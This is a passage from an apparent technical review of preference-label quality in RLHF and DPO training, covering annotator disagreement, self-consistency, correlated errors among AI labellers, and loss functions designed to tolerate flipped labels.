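| Before this training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label for every pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

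Training on one randomly chosen label per pair worked as well as training only on pairs with unanimous labels, at a third of the labelling cost. With a second kind of reward model, which reads both replies together, the unanimous data scored slightly higher, at 72.9% against 72.5%, but this difference is too small to show which is better. The unanimous set was cleaner but smaller, because it left out every disputed pair. Random errors also tend to cancel across many similar pairs.

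Agreement mattered much more in the test data. All three models improved by about four points on the unanimous test, but the single-label test showed almost no improvement. A developer who had only the single-label test might have concluded that training had failed.

Nie and colleagues warn that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. The unanimous test contains only pairs on which people agree, so it can't measure how the models handle disputed ones.

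Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement by measuring the trained language model. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale when trained on all the individual toxicity ratings, and by 0.229 when trained on average ratings. The reduction was 0.158 with majority votes, 0.146 with a single rating per answer and only 0.039 with ratings on which everyone agreed. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the answers, so the model trained on unanimous ratings probably had far less data to learn from. The gap between average and single ratings is harder to explain by the amount of data, since both methods keep one rating for every answer.

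Combining several people's judgements helped here, unlike in the Meta experiment. The type of label may explain the difference, because an average on a five-point scale records how strongly people object to an answer, while a vote between two replies records only which one won.

### Experts and crowd workers

Changing who labels the data can change the labels without changing the headline result. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. In 2,885 of these comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other, as did the two experts. The two groups still gave different labels in 23.6% of those 2,885 cases. They chose opposite winners in 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. For the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from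 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one breaks ties within a group.

Yet both groups put the six models in exactly the same order. Opposing differences on individual items mostly cancelled in the averages.

Switching annotator groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, less than the gap between most of the six models. When Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. A change becomes more likely as more models are spread over the same range of scores. The estimated chance is 86% with ten models, and with twenty a change is almost certain.

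Preference training also uses the labels one pair at a time. DPO would push a model in opposite directions on about one in eleven of those 2,885 comparisons, depending on whether it used the experts' labels or the crowd's. Jha didn't train any models, so the effect on model behavior is unknown.

### Voting and shared errors

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several per pair and keep the majority. If each annotator independently errs with probability $e$, a majority of three is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

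$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

With $e$ at 0.2, this is 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4%. With five annotators the figure falls to 5.8%.

But suppose that half of the errors are shared. On 10% of the pairs, every annotator falls for the same thing, perhaps a longer answer with a confident tone. On the other 90%, each errs independently one time in nine. Each annotator is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but voting now helps much less:

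| Annotators per pair | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 10% |

Shared errors also make the annotators look more reliable. Two of them would now agree on 82% of pairs, compared with 68% when their errors are independent, although neither has become more accurate.

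Voting also costs money, since three labels on each of 10,000 pairs cost as much as one label on each of 30,000. For subjective training data, the Meta result suggests buying more pairs and saving repeated labels for the test set. The case for voting is stronger for questions with a right answer, where a wrong label trains the model on something false.

### Whether AI labellers can replace people

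AI labellers agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students and six AI models to judge 300 pairs of Chinese answers. The students agreed with one another 77 to 80% of the time, and the models about 90 to 96%. GPT-4 agreed with the students 79 to 89% of the time, a higher range than the students reached among themselves.

Fewer random errors by the models would explain this. Two people who each err independently on 12% of pairs would agree with each other on 79%, but each would agree with a perfect labeller on 88%. But shared errors would also raise agreement among the models.

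Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far AI labellers make the same errors. If $n$ labellers have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, together they provide about as much evidence as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten labellers, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had errors with a correlation of 0.21, so their votes contained as much evidence as those of about 3.5 independent labellers. This figure doesn't predict the accuracy of the majority vote. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 92% on a set of pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent labellers. Using models from different companies helped little, since their errors were about as correlated as those of models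 from the same company.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the same three models averaged only 71%, and their majority vote scored 68%, with ties counted as wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar problem with a panel of nine AI judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

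Models can agree closely with each other and still match human labels poorly. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had models judge whether a source article supported its summary. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. But an older model trained specifically for this task correlated better with the human labels, at 0.59 against at most 0.50 for the two newer models. Part of that advantage may come from having learned the raters' quirks.

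Models are also less accurate on hard comparisons. On the research reports, GPT-5 picked the experts' choice only about 60% of the time, and the best method that Lv and colleagues trained reached 65.7%. The practical ceiling seems higher than the 71.4% they take from the experts' agreement, because the model had to predict a majority vote, which is more reliable than one expert's opinion. If each expert independently erred 17% of the time, a perfect labeller would match the majority on about 92% of pairs.

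An AI judge's agreement with human labels can also depend on who gave them. Jha tested three open models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more with crowd workers than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The judge with the largest gap also reversed its verdict most often when the two answers swapped places. A developer who checks an AI labeller only against crowd labels could easily overestimate how well it would replace experts.

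The most useful evidence on combining the two comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million, using a process with two stages:

1. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. AI labellers then judged similar pairs, with some of the human-checked ones as examples in their prompts. A reward model learned from the AI labels, and its errors on the human-checked pairs showed which kinds of pair to label next. After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs.
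2. Two reward models, one of them trained only on the human-checked pairs, filtered the remaining millions without further human work. AI labellers judged some of the pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the original label.

In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with AI labellers alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI labellers human-checked examples added 0.9 points over AI labelling alone. Adding more pairs didn't make up for poor checking, as another 12 million unfiltered pairs in an early version of the dataset did not improve on the starting model.

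How much human annotators improved the score depended heavily on how they worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it from 71.0 to 71.4, a gain smaller than the 0.6-point difference the researchers had found between their batches of data. When annotators had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, the score was 72.1. When they followed the full protocol, which required them to search the web to check factual claims and run the code in programming answers, it was 74.2.

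That protocol also let annotators consult AI models, as long as they made the final decision themselves, so the comparison is partly between AI alone and people using AI. The AI labellers were models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better alone, but a developer would still need some carefully checked human labels to find out.

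## Whether the same annotator gives the same answer twice

When two annotators disagree about which response in a pair is better, they may have different preferences, or one of them may have made a mistake. Asking the same annotator again later helps distinguish these cases, because a difference in taste between two people can't explain why one person changes their answer. Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated pairs that an annotator labels the same way both times.

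An annotator can give the same answers every time and still be wrong. One who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice, even when the longer answer wrongly recommends bleach for a stained jumper. A low rate of self-agreement is more informative, because someone who picks blotting on Monday and bleach on Thursday has made a mistake on one of those days, changed their mind, or had no firm preference.

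### Why the evidence is thin

Few preference datasets contain repeated pairs. Asking the same person to judge a pair again costs as much as asking for a judgement of a new pair, but adds no new pair to train on, so developers have little reason to pay for it.

Studies outside preference data also rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported it, more than half of them on machine translation. Where the interval between labels was clear, most had collected both in the same session, when annotators may simply remember their first answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found no self-agreement data for the human labels in existing benchmarks of generated text.

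Abercrombie and colleagues had crowd workers label 50 items from each of four datasets, on tasks such as spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, then label them again two weeks later. The 16 who finished both rounds gave the same label 74.2% of the time. Individual scores ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless workers can't explain the result. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, which probably lowered the figure.

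Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. If all 16 had held identical views but been just as inconsistent, any two of them would still have disagreed about 25.8% of the time, as often as each disagreed with their own earlier labels. They actually disagreed 33.3% of the time. By this rough measure, inconsistency within each person could account for about three quarters of the disagreement between annotators, and lasting differences between people for the rest.

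Abercrombie and colleagues suggest using the two measures together to diagnose disagreement. If people repeat their own labels but differ from one another, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the items are probably ambiguous or the work is poor. The idea is sensible, but the experiment didn't confirm it. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and often disagreed. Even after they settled these disagreements, the categories didn't predict either measure.

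### The same preference pairs, three days later

The most direct test on preference pairs comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people prefer answers that draw on a chatbot's memory of them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history, and a model answered each question twice, once with access to notes about the participant and once without. Participants then said which answer they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Because the questions were their own, they didn't have to guess what someone else would want.

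Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 51 cases, or 68.0%.

Agreement converts into a label error rate for one person's two labels just as it does for two annotators. If each label misses the participant's real preference with probability $e$, independently of the other, then

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

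Solving for $e$, and taking the smaller of the two solutions, gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}}{2}$$

When agreement is 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and $e$ is 20%. The last column below gives the error rates that correspond to a 95% confidence interval for the agreement.

| First preference | Same side again | Agreement | Implied error rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
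| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% | 9–28% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% | 15–50% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% | 13–32% |

Random answers would produce an error rate of 50%, so the data can't rule out that slight preferences were worthless as labels. The ranges for strong and slight preferences also overlap a good deal. Strong preferences are very likely more stable, but 75 pairs are too few to establish it. The true margins of error are wider than these ranges, because ten people supplied all the pairs and one inconsistent person could shift the result.

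The researchers nevertheless built and tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 judgements that had favored one answer.

The 20% also depends on the assumptions behind the formula:

- **Equal difficulty.** The formula treats every pair as equally easy to get wrong. Suppose instead that participants tossed a coin on 64% of the pairs and never erred on the rest. Agreement would again be 68%, but the error rate would be 32%.
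- **Independence.** A participant who remembers the first choice may repeat it, mistake included. A participant with a systematic error, such as favoring longer answers, will also repeat it. Both make the labels look better than they are.
- **Two outcomes.** A participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" didn't choose the same side again, so the 24 misses may include some ties. If eight of them were ties, agreement on the other 67 pairs would be 76% and the implied error rate 14%.

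The same formula gave an error rate of about 17% for the experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues. That figure came from disagreement between people, so it counted differences of opinion as errors. The 20% figure excludes those differences, although it may include changes of mind.

### Why ratings of similarity were steadier

Another study seems to point the other way. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5 for overall similarity, similarity of form and similarity of meaning. Each annotator saw three of the pairs again, with the answers in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between, which gave 24 repeats for each rating. The annotators gave exactly the same score in 16 of the 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.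 No score changed by more than one point.

The exact-match rate for overall similarity, 67%, is almost the same as the 68% in the memory study, but matching one of five scores is harder than choosing the same side. Comparing the size of the changes is fairer. In the memory study, someone who first called an answer "much better" and then didn't choose it had moved at least two points on the scale. That happened in 12 of 46 cases, while none of the 72 cases in the similarity study changed by two points or more.

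The task probably explains part of this. Annotators can judge similarity by checking whether both answers use lists or make the same recommendation. Qiu and colleagues also gave annotators worked examples and told them not to judge which answer was better. To state a preference, an annotator has to decide how much a clear layout matters compared with an extra detail, and may weigh the two differently next time.

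The interval also differed, with the similarity repeats coming within one session and those in the memory study coming three days later. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which annotators became less consistent as the interval grew. Nobody has varied both the task and the interval in the same experiment, so we don't know how much each contributed.

### AI labellers contradict themselves too

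Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three AI judges three times each on the same comparisons of chatbot conversations, with the same instructions. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. If the rest all split two to one, two runs agreed on about 74% of the comparisons on average, which is close to the figure for crowd workers.

A developer can make an AI judge give the same answer each time by switching off the random sampling that varies its output. This didn't make Qwen more accurate at judging whether summaries were faithful to their sources. It scored 79.4% on average with sampling and 79.2% without. Taking the majority answer from three runs with sampling scored slightly higher, at 80.6%.

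In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), human annotators and a Claude model each scored the sections of 50 research papers twice. The humans gave the same section the top score both times for 74% of the papers, and the model's scores were more repeatable. The researchers warn that this does not show the model is more accurate, since a model can repeat the same bias in every run.

### Answers with no preference behind them

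Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people's answers can be unstable. The political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion but to answer anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. Later work in psychology found that people also form preferences on the spot, from whatever comes to mind when they are asked. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

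In their ICML position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators do the same when they judge AI answers. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as with blotting and bleach, but worry more about judgements that involve values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

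Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. For the typical annotator, the share was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

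These rates are less informative than they seem, because many of the matched items weren't the same. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts and answers, and annotators don't contradict themselves by giving different scores to different answers. A check on a much larger set of PRISM pairs, in the paper's appendix, found a rate of 55% instead of 19.9%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs one includes.

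No one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers say one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of them. The other three pairs are better evidence because the two prompts in each ask for the same thing in different words. Annotators' two ratings for these pairs were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

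### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given inconsistent scores to exactly the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example, from one annotator | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A standard greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
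| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading, or confusion about the task | An answer that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, here not yet settled | An answer that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

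The researchers recommend that developers leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the instructions or screen annotators where there is confusion. They recommend that only genuine preferences count fully as training data.

The distinctions are useful, but the researchers sorted only 44 cases, all selected because the scores were inconsistent, so the results can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers in general. The researchers also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought nobody could about a greeting, so the finding that all 18 generic exchanges were non-attitudes follows largely from the method. An annotator who moved the slider carelessly could also have produced the scores of 10, 50 and 100.

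### Inconsistent annotators and lenient ratings

If inconsistent annotators erred equally in both directions, their mistakes would mostly cancel. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't, at least when judging harm. For each PluriHarms annotator, they took the ratings of all prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and compared how much those varied with how much the same person's ratings varied in general:

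$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same size}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all annotators, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm rating. The researchers conclude that less consistent annotators are more permissive, and that treating everyone equally makes the combined label too lenient.

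But this ratio doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. One annotator might give 20 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for a pupil's home address, while another might give 90 to both. The first would have a higher ratio on privacy, even if they would repeat both scores exactly a month later. Some of the "consistent" annotators may therefore be people who rate everything on a sensitive theme as harmful, which would also explain why their averages are higher.

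To see what this does to labels, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's appendix suggests a lower figure, since panels from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%. The 18.6% apparently also counts the 11 labels changed by panels from the less consistent half.

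Even 17 flips may overstate the effect of inconsistency. About two thirds of the prompts were meant to be borderline, so many majorities were probably narrow. Drawing panels from a random half of the annotators might also have flipped some of them, but the simulation didn't include that comparison.

### How much instability matters for training

A common reply is that random inconsistency averages out, and inconsistent annotators can indeed produce a stable average. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared AI answers containing advertisements. When the researchers split the labels at random and estimated preferences from each half, the reliability was about 0.97 out of 1. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets, makes the general point that combined labels tend to become more repeatable as more people contribute, although agreement between individuals doesn't depend on how many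 there are.

Averaging ratings doesn't remove errors that most people make in the same direction. The two reactor prompts asked for much the same thing, but their average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, each from about 90 people. More annotators would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't close it. A model trained on such ratings could learn to react to alarming words instead of how dangerous the request is.

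Another reply is that an inconsistent annotator may have a weak preference rather than be making mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model, which underlies reward models and DPO, already allows for this. If an annotator's hidden scores for two answers differ by 1.4 points, the model predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer 80% of the time, and so make the same choice twice 68% of the time. The 20% error rate and a 1.4-point preference therefore describe the same data. In the memory study, the equivalent gap is 1.7 points for strong preferences and 0.9 for slight ones. On this reading, the labels need no correction if there are enough of them for a reward model to learn the size of the gap. More elaborate versions of the Bradley-Terry model can also give each annotator or item its own noise level.

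Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that are real but weak, but they object that a single noise model can't separate those from choices that reflect no preference. That seems a minor problem when annotators have no preference between two responses, since choices that split evenly train a reward model to score both the same, which is about right. The objection is stronger when something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the responses, tips the choice. A noise model will treat that effect as a preference unless someone specifies what to look for.

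Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent answers, and the evidence doesn't rule it out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this explanation because inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited only workers with perfect approval records but still name inattention as a possible cause.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people picked the better of two AI answers, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the chosen answer for the rejected one. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed every one. Some then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, while others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice. Missing a swap shows that people don't remember their choice well or don't much mind which answer they get, but not that they would choose differently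 if asked again.

People can also change their answers for good reasons. A participant in the memory study who wanted a detailed recipe on Monday may have wanted a quick one by Thursday. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled the role of each one, three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The episodes began in similar places each time, but agreement on the labels was low (kappas of 0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the expert tended to start the same role one step earlier or later than before. Shvets argues that more than one reading can be legitimate, and that forcing a single answer would lose this information. The study had only one reader, who had also invented the labels, so it shows that changes can follow a pattern, but not how often they are justified.

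No one has yet shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better language model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question even for reward models. Their filter discards half the annotators, so a developer who used it would lose a lot of data. Meta's experiment with one random label per pair also suggests that reward models can tolerate a fair amount of random disagreement.

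## What wrong labels cost, and whether an algorithm can correct for them

In an ordinary preference dataset nobody knows which labels are wrong, so researchers can't directly measure how much those labels harm the model. Instead, they reverse a random share of the labels, called the flip rate, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the original labels. They can then repeat the training with a different loss function to see how much of the damage it prevents. If a different loss function could prevent all of it, developers would have little reason to pay for accurate labels.

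### The cost of random flips

Two similar experiments gave quite different answers. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained a Llama 3.2 model of the same size on HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. These are the win rates with plain DPO:

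| Study and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |

On HH-RLHF, the same flip rate lowered scores by about 5 points in one study and 16 in the other. The judges were different (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5), but the baseline probably matters more. Wang and colleagues compared each model with the SFT model it started from, so a score of 50% means that preference training achieved nothing. Flipping 40% of the labels cut DPO's margin above 50% from 35.4 points to 19.8. Nishimori and colleagues compared their models with fixed reference answers, and started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow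 instructions. That model may have beaten many of the reference answers before DPO began, and wrong labels can only take away what preference training added.

The same reasoning explains why flipped labels affected two measures differently in *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety training. DPO without flipped labels raised the model's win rate from 40.2% to 44.2% and cut the share of unsafe answers from 73.3% to 57.1%. With 30% of the labels flipped, the win rate was 41.8% and the unsafe share was 69.1%. The flips lowered the win rate only slightly because DPO had barely raised it, but they undid about three quarters of the much larger reduction in unsafe answers.

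Training a reward model first doesn't avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 20 answers from the SFT model. On HH-RLHF, the win rate of the chosen answers fell from 80.0% to 69.7% as the flip rate rose to 40%.

A dataset with no added flips can still contain wrong labels. Repeated labelling suggests that one person gets about a fifth of labels wrong. If the original labels had that error rate, flipping 40% of them at random would make 44% wrong in total. Most labels would still be correct, which is why DPO can still learn something.

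The harm comes largely from how DPO weights its updates. Suppose the model already scores the better answer 2 points higher on DPO's scale. A correct label then gets a weight of 0.12 and a wrong one gets 0.88, so it takes about seven correct labels to offset one wrong one.

### Corrections that treat every pair alike

The simplest remedy is label smoothing, the method behind conservative DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the gap by which the model favors the answer labelled better, so that the ordinary DPO loss is $\ell(\Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$. If the developer believes that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong, the smoothed loss is

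$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, label smoothing stops widening the gap between the two answers once the model gives the labelled answer an 80% chance of being preferred. This makes the model more cautious, but random flips already have that effect. If everyone really prefers blotting to bleach and 20% of the labels are flipped, plain DPO trains the model toward a probability of 80%. Adding smoothing lowers that target to 68%, even further from the true value of 100%.

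Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a 20% flip rate, the two coefficients are 0.8/0.6 = 1.333 and 0.2/0.6 = 0.333. For the jumper pair, if the model favors blotting by 0.5, the ordinary loss is 0.474 when the label is blotting and 0.974 when it is bleach.

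- With the correct label, the robust loss is 1.333 × 0.474 − 0.333 × 0.974 = 0.307.
- With the flipped label, it is 1.333 × 0.974 − 0.333 × 0.474 = 1.141.
- Over many such pairs, the average is 0.8 × 0.307 + 0.2 × 1.141 = 0.474.

The corrected loss equals the loss that correct labels would have produced, but only on average. The correction adds a third to the weight of every pair, including the wrong ones, and it keeps pushing apart the two responses in correctly labeled pairs long after the model has learned them. The developer also has to know the error rate, and the earlier estimate of 20% had a range of 13% to 32%. Across that range, the added weight varies from 0.18 to 0.89.

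Other losses give less weight to any label that the model strongly contradicts. Wang and colleagues propose one called UDPO. Apart from a constant, it is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing this label if a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels are flipped. Nishimori and colleagues use losses for which $\ell(\Delta) + \ell(-\Delta)$ is constant, such as the sigmoid loss, $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, this loss becomes 0.6 times its original value plus 0.2. Its minimum stays in the same place, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate.

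The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the labelled answer when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A negative gap means the model contradicts the label.

| Gap | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | UDPO | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

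The next table gives the HH-RLHF win rates with no added flips and with 40% flipped.

| Loss | Nishimori and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 → 79.6 | 85.4 → 69.8 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 → 79.7 | 85.3 → 70.9 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 → 79.7 | 88.0 → 84.4 |
| UDPO | not run | 90.8 → 85.6 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 → 82.1 | not run |

Label smoothing hardly helped in either study. Robust DPO helped a great deal in one and not at all in the other, perhaps because of how each team set $\varepsilon$. Nishimori and colleagues used the rate of the flips they had added, which doesn't include errors already in the data, while Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings.

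UDPO with 40% of the labels flipped did as well as plain DPO with none flipped. Its lead over DPO grew from 5 points to 16 as the labels got worse, as one would expect if UDPO compensates for bad labels. But on the Reddit summaries, UDPO beat DPO by 14 points even with no added flips, and so did IPO, which wasn't designed to correct labels. Since DPO variants hardly differ on ordinary data once each is well tuned, part of UDPO's lead may come from a weak DPO baseline.

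Discounting unusual labels can also discard real disagreement. Wang and colleagues prove that setting $\varepsilon$ too high does no harm, but they assume that everyone would prefer the same answer if nobody made mistakes. Suppose three in four annotators really prefer a short reply and one in four a full explanation. With $\varepsilon$ at 25% or more, UDPO treats all the dissent as error, and the ideal model assigns a probability of 100% to the short reply being better. The sigmoid loss has the same effect with any majority, however narrow. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that losses of this type recover the order of the answers but not how strongly people prefer one to another.

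### Weighting each pair separately

A natural improvement is to estimate which labels are wrong and correct only those. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every pair its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the model's estimate of the chance that the labelled answer is truly preferred, the probability of seeing that label is

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

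A weight of 1 means full trust, as in DPO. At one half the label has no effect, and at zero the method treats it as reversed. Training works like this:

1. Train the model with ordinary DPO, so that it has some idea of which answers are better.
2. Compute the gap for every pair and divide it by a measure of how widely the gaps vary across the dataset.
3. Keep the weight at 1 if the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. Otherwise lower the weight. In the language-model runs the cut-off was 0.85 units, and a label contradicted by 2 units got a weight of 0.66 on the first pass.
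4. Train further with the new weights, then recompute them.

A penalty for lowering weights stops the method from explaining away every inconvenient label.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the labels without added flips, so a method that scores 50% does as well as that baseline. PLC-DPO is another recent method that adjusts each pair separately.

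| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | not run | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | not run | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

In the last two rows, the methods appear to remove all the harm from random errors, but the judge was a reward model. Its preferences may resemble those of the model that labelled UltraFeedback, or it may give higher scores to a style that these methods happen to encourage. Both methods also became slightly less accurate at predicting the clean labels, which is odd if they were recovering the true preferences.

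Finding wrong labels probably does not explain the result. The method of Luo and colleagues flagged only 30 to 31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the correctly labeled ones. With 10,000 pairs and a 20% flip rate, that would be about 600 of the 2,000 flipped pairs and 960 of the 8,000 correct ones. PLC-DPO targeted flipped pairs no better than chance, yet it performed just as well. Perhaps both methods mainly stop a few strongly contradicted pairs from dominating training. *CompassDPO* also suggests this, since limiting the influence of the pairs with the highest losses helped more than partly reversing suspicious labels.

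### What a single label can reveal

Better engineering may find more of the flips, but there is a limit. Luo and colleagues consider an ideal detector that knows the true gap $d$ between two answers, in the Bradley-Terry sense, and has to decide from one label whether someone flipped it. If flipped and sound labels are equally common, the detector's error rate can't be lower than

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

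Sound labels also favor the worse answer this often. When the answers are close, many people sincerely prefer the one most others would reject, and their labels look the same as flipped ones. The last column below applies Bayes' rule with a more realistic flip rate of 20%.

| True gap | Sound labels for the better answer | Lowest possible detection error | Chance that a label for the worse answer is a flip |
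|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 29% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 65% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 93% |

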